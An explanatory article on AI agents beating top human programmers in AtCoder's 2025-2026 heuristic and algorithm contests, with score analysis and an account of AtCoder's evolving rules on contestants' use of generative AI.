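Hiroomi Nochide, an optimization specialist who wrote the problem, had expected contestants to first choose an overall plan using beam search or a greedy method, which takes whichever step looks best at the moment. They would then refine the details with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also started with a greedy method and continued with annealing, but its greedy method valued machines that were not yet running as if they were already productive. Otherwise, a greedy method can easily pass over an investment whose benefits come only later. The program also kept making large changes to the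 overall plan during annealing.

AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata thought these large changes probably gave the agent its advantage. Ordinary annealing changes one or two steps at a time, which makes it hard to move the investment from one series of machines to another. Suppose the move takes six small changes, and each of the first five makes the plan worse by 3 points. At a temperature of 1, annealing accepts each of those five about 5 percent of the time, so the chance of accepting all five is about 3 in 10 million. ALE-Agent's program could rebuild a large part of the plan in a single change, and annealing then accepted or rejected only the finished result.

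Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm. It went beyond what the problem's author expected, but yosupo, who finished second, also used large changes to the plan, so a strong human contestant could find the main idea within the same four hours. The agent used a greater variety of large changes, and its code was very fast, with many small speedups that a person would hardly have had time to write.

Nochide had expected the problem to be difficult for language models, because he believed a high score required insights that contestants get from experimenting with greedy methods. He said the result stunned him. He did not find those insights in the agent's logs, and he judged that people had still done better on the greedy part. The agent had won through a huge number of trials and a better annealing method.

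Iwata's comments more strongly challenge the idea that people find strategies and models only refine them. In earlier contests, he said, ALE-Agent tended to choose an approach the author expected and placed well by implementing and optimizing it better than most people. This time it went further. One contest is weak evidence of a general change. Both men's comments come from Sakana AI's announcement, but neither works for the company, and Nochide's assessment is not entirely favorable.

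People were still winning most of these contests. AHC058 was ALE-Agent's first victory, and Sakana AI knew of no earlier win by any other AI. Humans therefore presumably won the AHCs between the Tokyo final and December, perhaps with some of the AI assistance that AtCoder then allowed. Across all its results, the agent had a rating of 2,592, equivalent to 66th place among active users. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists the twelve qualifiers for the next World Tour Finals, whose ratings ranged from 2,904 to 3,332. Because the rating favors occasional brilliant results, 66th place may overstate the agent's strength.

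### The Heuristic final of July 2026

OpenAI returned to Tokyo with a new system seven months after AHC058. AtCoder again ran an exhibition match between humans and AI, but this time the Heuristic final lasted two days. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second.

The longer format could have helped either side. AI systems had done worse on the long contests in ALE-Bench, but an AI agent can keep writing and testing programs overnight, when a person has to sleep. AtCoder's contest page prohibited submissions during the break but did not prohibit work on the program. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agent used those hours.

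Understanding AI reported that the organizers also chose a problem designed to help humans succeed. If they chose well, the result is more impressive. It is hard to know whether they did, since Nochide had also expected AHC058 to be difficult for language models, and an AI won it.

Nobody earned the 600,000-yen Humanity Prevails Award, because OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors".

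Dębiak was commenting as an observer, since he is not among the twelve finalists AtCoder listed. The list runs from the second-ranked qualifier to the thirteenth, which suggests that the top-ranked one declined or could not come, but it is unclear whether that was Dębiak. The field included terry_u16, the runner-up among the humans in 2025, montplusa, who had finished fifth, and yosupo, whom ALE-Agent had beaten in December. When AtCoder asked the finalists which programmers they respected, yosupo answered that ChatGPT Pro was now among them. Another finalist, nikaj, listed "Not letting AI win" as an aim for the contest.

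Dębiak did not compete in the 2026 final, so it was a rematch between OpenAI and the returning finalists, all of whom had lost to its model in 2025. His absence weakened the human side, but he probably would not have changed the result, judging by his own estimate of the margin. He told Understanding AI that he guessed humans would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict exactly.

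Working time is a sensible measure here because scores can be misleading. If AtCoder used the same relative scores as in 2025, a program with the best answer on every test case would receive the maximum, which is 50 billion points on a provisional test of 50 cases, however far ahead it was. The other competitors' totals would show how much worse their answers were on average, but not how long they would need to catch up. In a heuristic contest, the first large improvement may take an hour, while a much smaller one later may take a day. Dębiak's estimate implies that people could have matched the AI's score, but would have needed more than twice the time they had.

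The contrast with 2025 is large even if his guess is too high. That year the lead changed hands several times in ten hours, and Dębiak's final score was 9.5 percent higher than the model's. A year later, one of the best judges of such contests thought the human finalists were days behind.

### The Algorithm final

The next day OpenAI's system competed in the Algorithm final, the division for which its models had not been good enough a year earlier. AtCoder judged every submission during the contest. The final lasted seven hours, Understanding AI reported. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), the page for a copy of the contest open to anyone, lists the same length, two hours more than in 2024.

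OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored the maximum 8,300 points. The best human, who competed as tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder, and no human solved problem C or E. Under the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), scoring 4,300 without those two problems requires solving A, B and D.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
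| A | 900 | solved in under an hour | solved |
| B | 900 | solved in under an hour | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved in under an hour | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved later than D | not solved |

The problems that were hardest for the humans were not always the hardest for the AI. None of the twelve humans solved Problem C in seven hours, but the AI solved it quickly. Problem D took the AI about three hours, and at least one human also solved it.

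The contest was also closer than it looks from the final scores. Two hours in, the AI had made several failed attempts at D and E. If it had solved neither, it would have finished with 3,300 points, and tour1st would have won with 4,300. Solving just one was enough to put it ahead, with 5,800. Its failed attempts did not lower its score, because AtCoder uses time and wrong answers only to break ties.

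Dębiak followed the contest on X and thought the AI's persistence was new. In his view, AI no longer either found a correct solution quickly or was completely helpless. This change is more interesting than the speed on A, B and C, because a system that can fail for two hours and then succeed benefits from a seven-hour contest much as a person does, while the earlier kind would gain little from the extra time.

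Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in university programming who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week, with a small "harness", a surrounding program that let the model use more computing power while it worked on a problem. The model had no internet access. In the remarks The Decoder reported, Minaiev did not say how much computing the system used, so its cost cannot be compared with ALE-Agent's $1,300.

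Minaiev had expected the system to solve everything, since in tests on earlier competitions it had usually needed less than an hour. But he said problems D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems in this final. If he was right, much of the ability that won the Algorithm final was less than six months old and did not yet exist at the 2025 finals in Tokyo.

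OpenAI had already done well in easier contests whose problems have exact solutions. In 2025 its system placed sixth when ranked with the 330 human participants in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Its entry the year before had been at the 49th percentile. Its models also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world finals for university teams, although an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the hardest one. These results made a good performance in the Algorithm final likely, but AtCoder's problems were so difficult that the time two of them took surprised even OpenAI's staff.

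At the award ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division. Understanding AI concluded that the finals were probably humans' last realistic chance to win a programming competition against top AI models. By Dębiak's account, the humans were already far behind in the Heuristic final. They did have a realistic chance in the Algorithm final, since the AI could have lost by failing on problems D and E. But it solved both after hours of work, and six months earlier it could not have solved most of the set, so there is little reason to expect another close contest under the same conditions.

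### AtCoder's rules on generative AI

OpenAI's system took part in Tokyo by invitation, but in AtCoder's regular contests people compete online from their own computers, and any of them might consult a chatbot. Once the public could use a model comparable to the one in the Algorithm final, AtCoder had to decide what its human rankings should measure. It had already changed its rules twice in the preceding year or so, and changed them again in August 2026.

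| | AHCs, June 2025 | Algorithm contests, October 2025 | Short AHCs, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot for ideas or code | allowed | banned | banned |
| AI code completion | allowed | banned | allowed with approved tools |
| Automated mass production of programs | banned | banned | banned |
| Translating the problem statement with AI | allowed | allowed with a set prompt | allowed with a set prompt |
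| Converting code to another programming language with AI | allowed | banned | allowed only for the contest's own tools, with a set prompt |

AtCoder published the June 2025 rules a month before Dębiak's win and applied them to all AHCs from AHC049 onward. It described generative AI as a tool that supports human creativity and said it had no policy of restricting all use. It objected only to automation with little human involvement, in which computing resources largely decide the result. It said recent research had shown that generating many programs and selecting the best could be extremely powerful in short contests. AtCoder did not name the research, but it had helped build ALE-Bench, and ALE-Agent had placed 21st in AHC047 four weeks before the announcement. In AHC058, ALE-Agent competed with special permission and made thousands of automated requests, which AtCoder had banned for ordinary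 contestants.

AtCoder was stricter about algorithm contests. It already restricted AI in its Beginner and Regular series, and in October 2025 it extended the restrictions to the Grand Contests, its hardest regularly held series. AtCoder explained in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) that limiting AI for coding and for ideas better preserved the joy of thinking through a solution. It banned AI code completion because suggestions can go well beyond what the programmer intended, which makes it hard to say where permissible help ends. It also banned using AI to translate code between programming languages, because AI had reportedly produced different code despite its instructions. A contestant who asked for a translation could then receive a better solution.

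The rules also cover web searches, because search engines now display AI-written answers. Contestants may not deliberately use these answers, but seeing one on the screen is not automatically a violation. AtCoder acknowledged that competitive programming has always relied on participants' integrity, and warned that it might take legal action if many people clearly broke the rules.

By August 2026 AtCoder no longer thought its AI rules for heuristic contests were sufficient. According to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), recent systems could develop ideas, write the code and improve it from the results, given only the problem statement. A contestant could therefore follow the old rules, automate nothing, and still leave most of the thinking to a chatbot. AtCoder was also concerned that contestants might gain places by paying for more expensive subscriptions, which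 can offer better models, more reasoning time and more attempts.

From AHC070 on 29 August 2026, contestants in short AHCs may not use conversational AI to understand the problem, find an approach, write or debug code, or analyze their scores. They may still use code-completion tools from three companies. AtCoder allowed these because heuristic programs tend to be much longer than those in algorithm contests, and typing them entirely by hand would be too burdensome. It also judged that the tools do little of the work the contest is meant to test, because they respond immediately without spending time on the overall approach, although it knew that a comment in the code can work like a request to a chatbot. AtCoder had reached a different conclusion for algorithm contests ten months earlier.

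A human victory in a short AHC is now easier to interpret because contestants are supposed to work without a chatbot. But it doesn't show how an AI system would have done unless AtCoder admits one to the same contest.

For long AHCs, AtCoder plans two divisions, one for humans only and one in which it assumes everyone uses AI. It has not set a date because it first has to change its contest system. It does not want to keep tightening the rules each time AI improves, since it expects writing large amounts of code without AI to become increasingly uncommon. Once the technology is cheap enough, it may offer an official AI service with the same credit limit for every contestant and ban all others. Using AI well would then be part of the contest.
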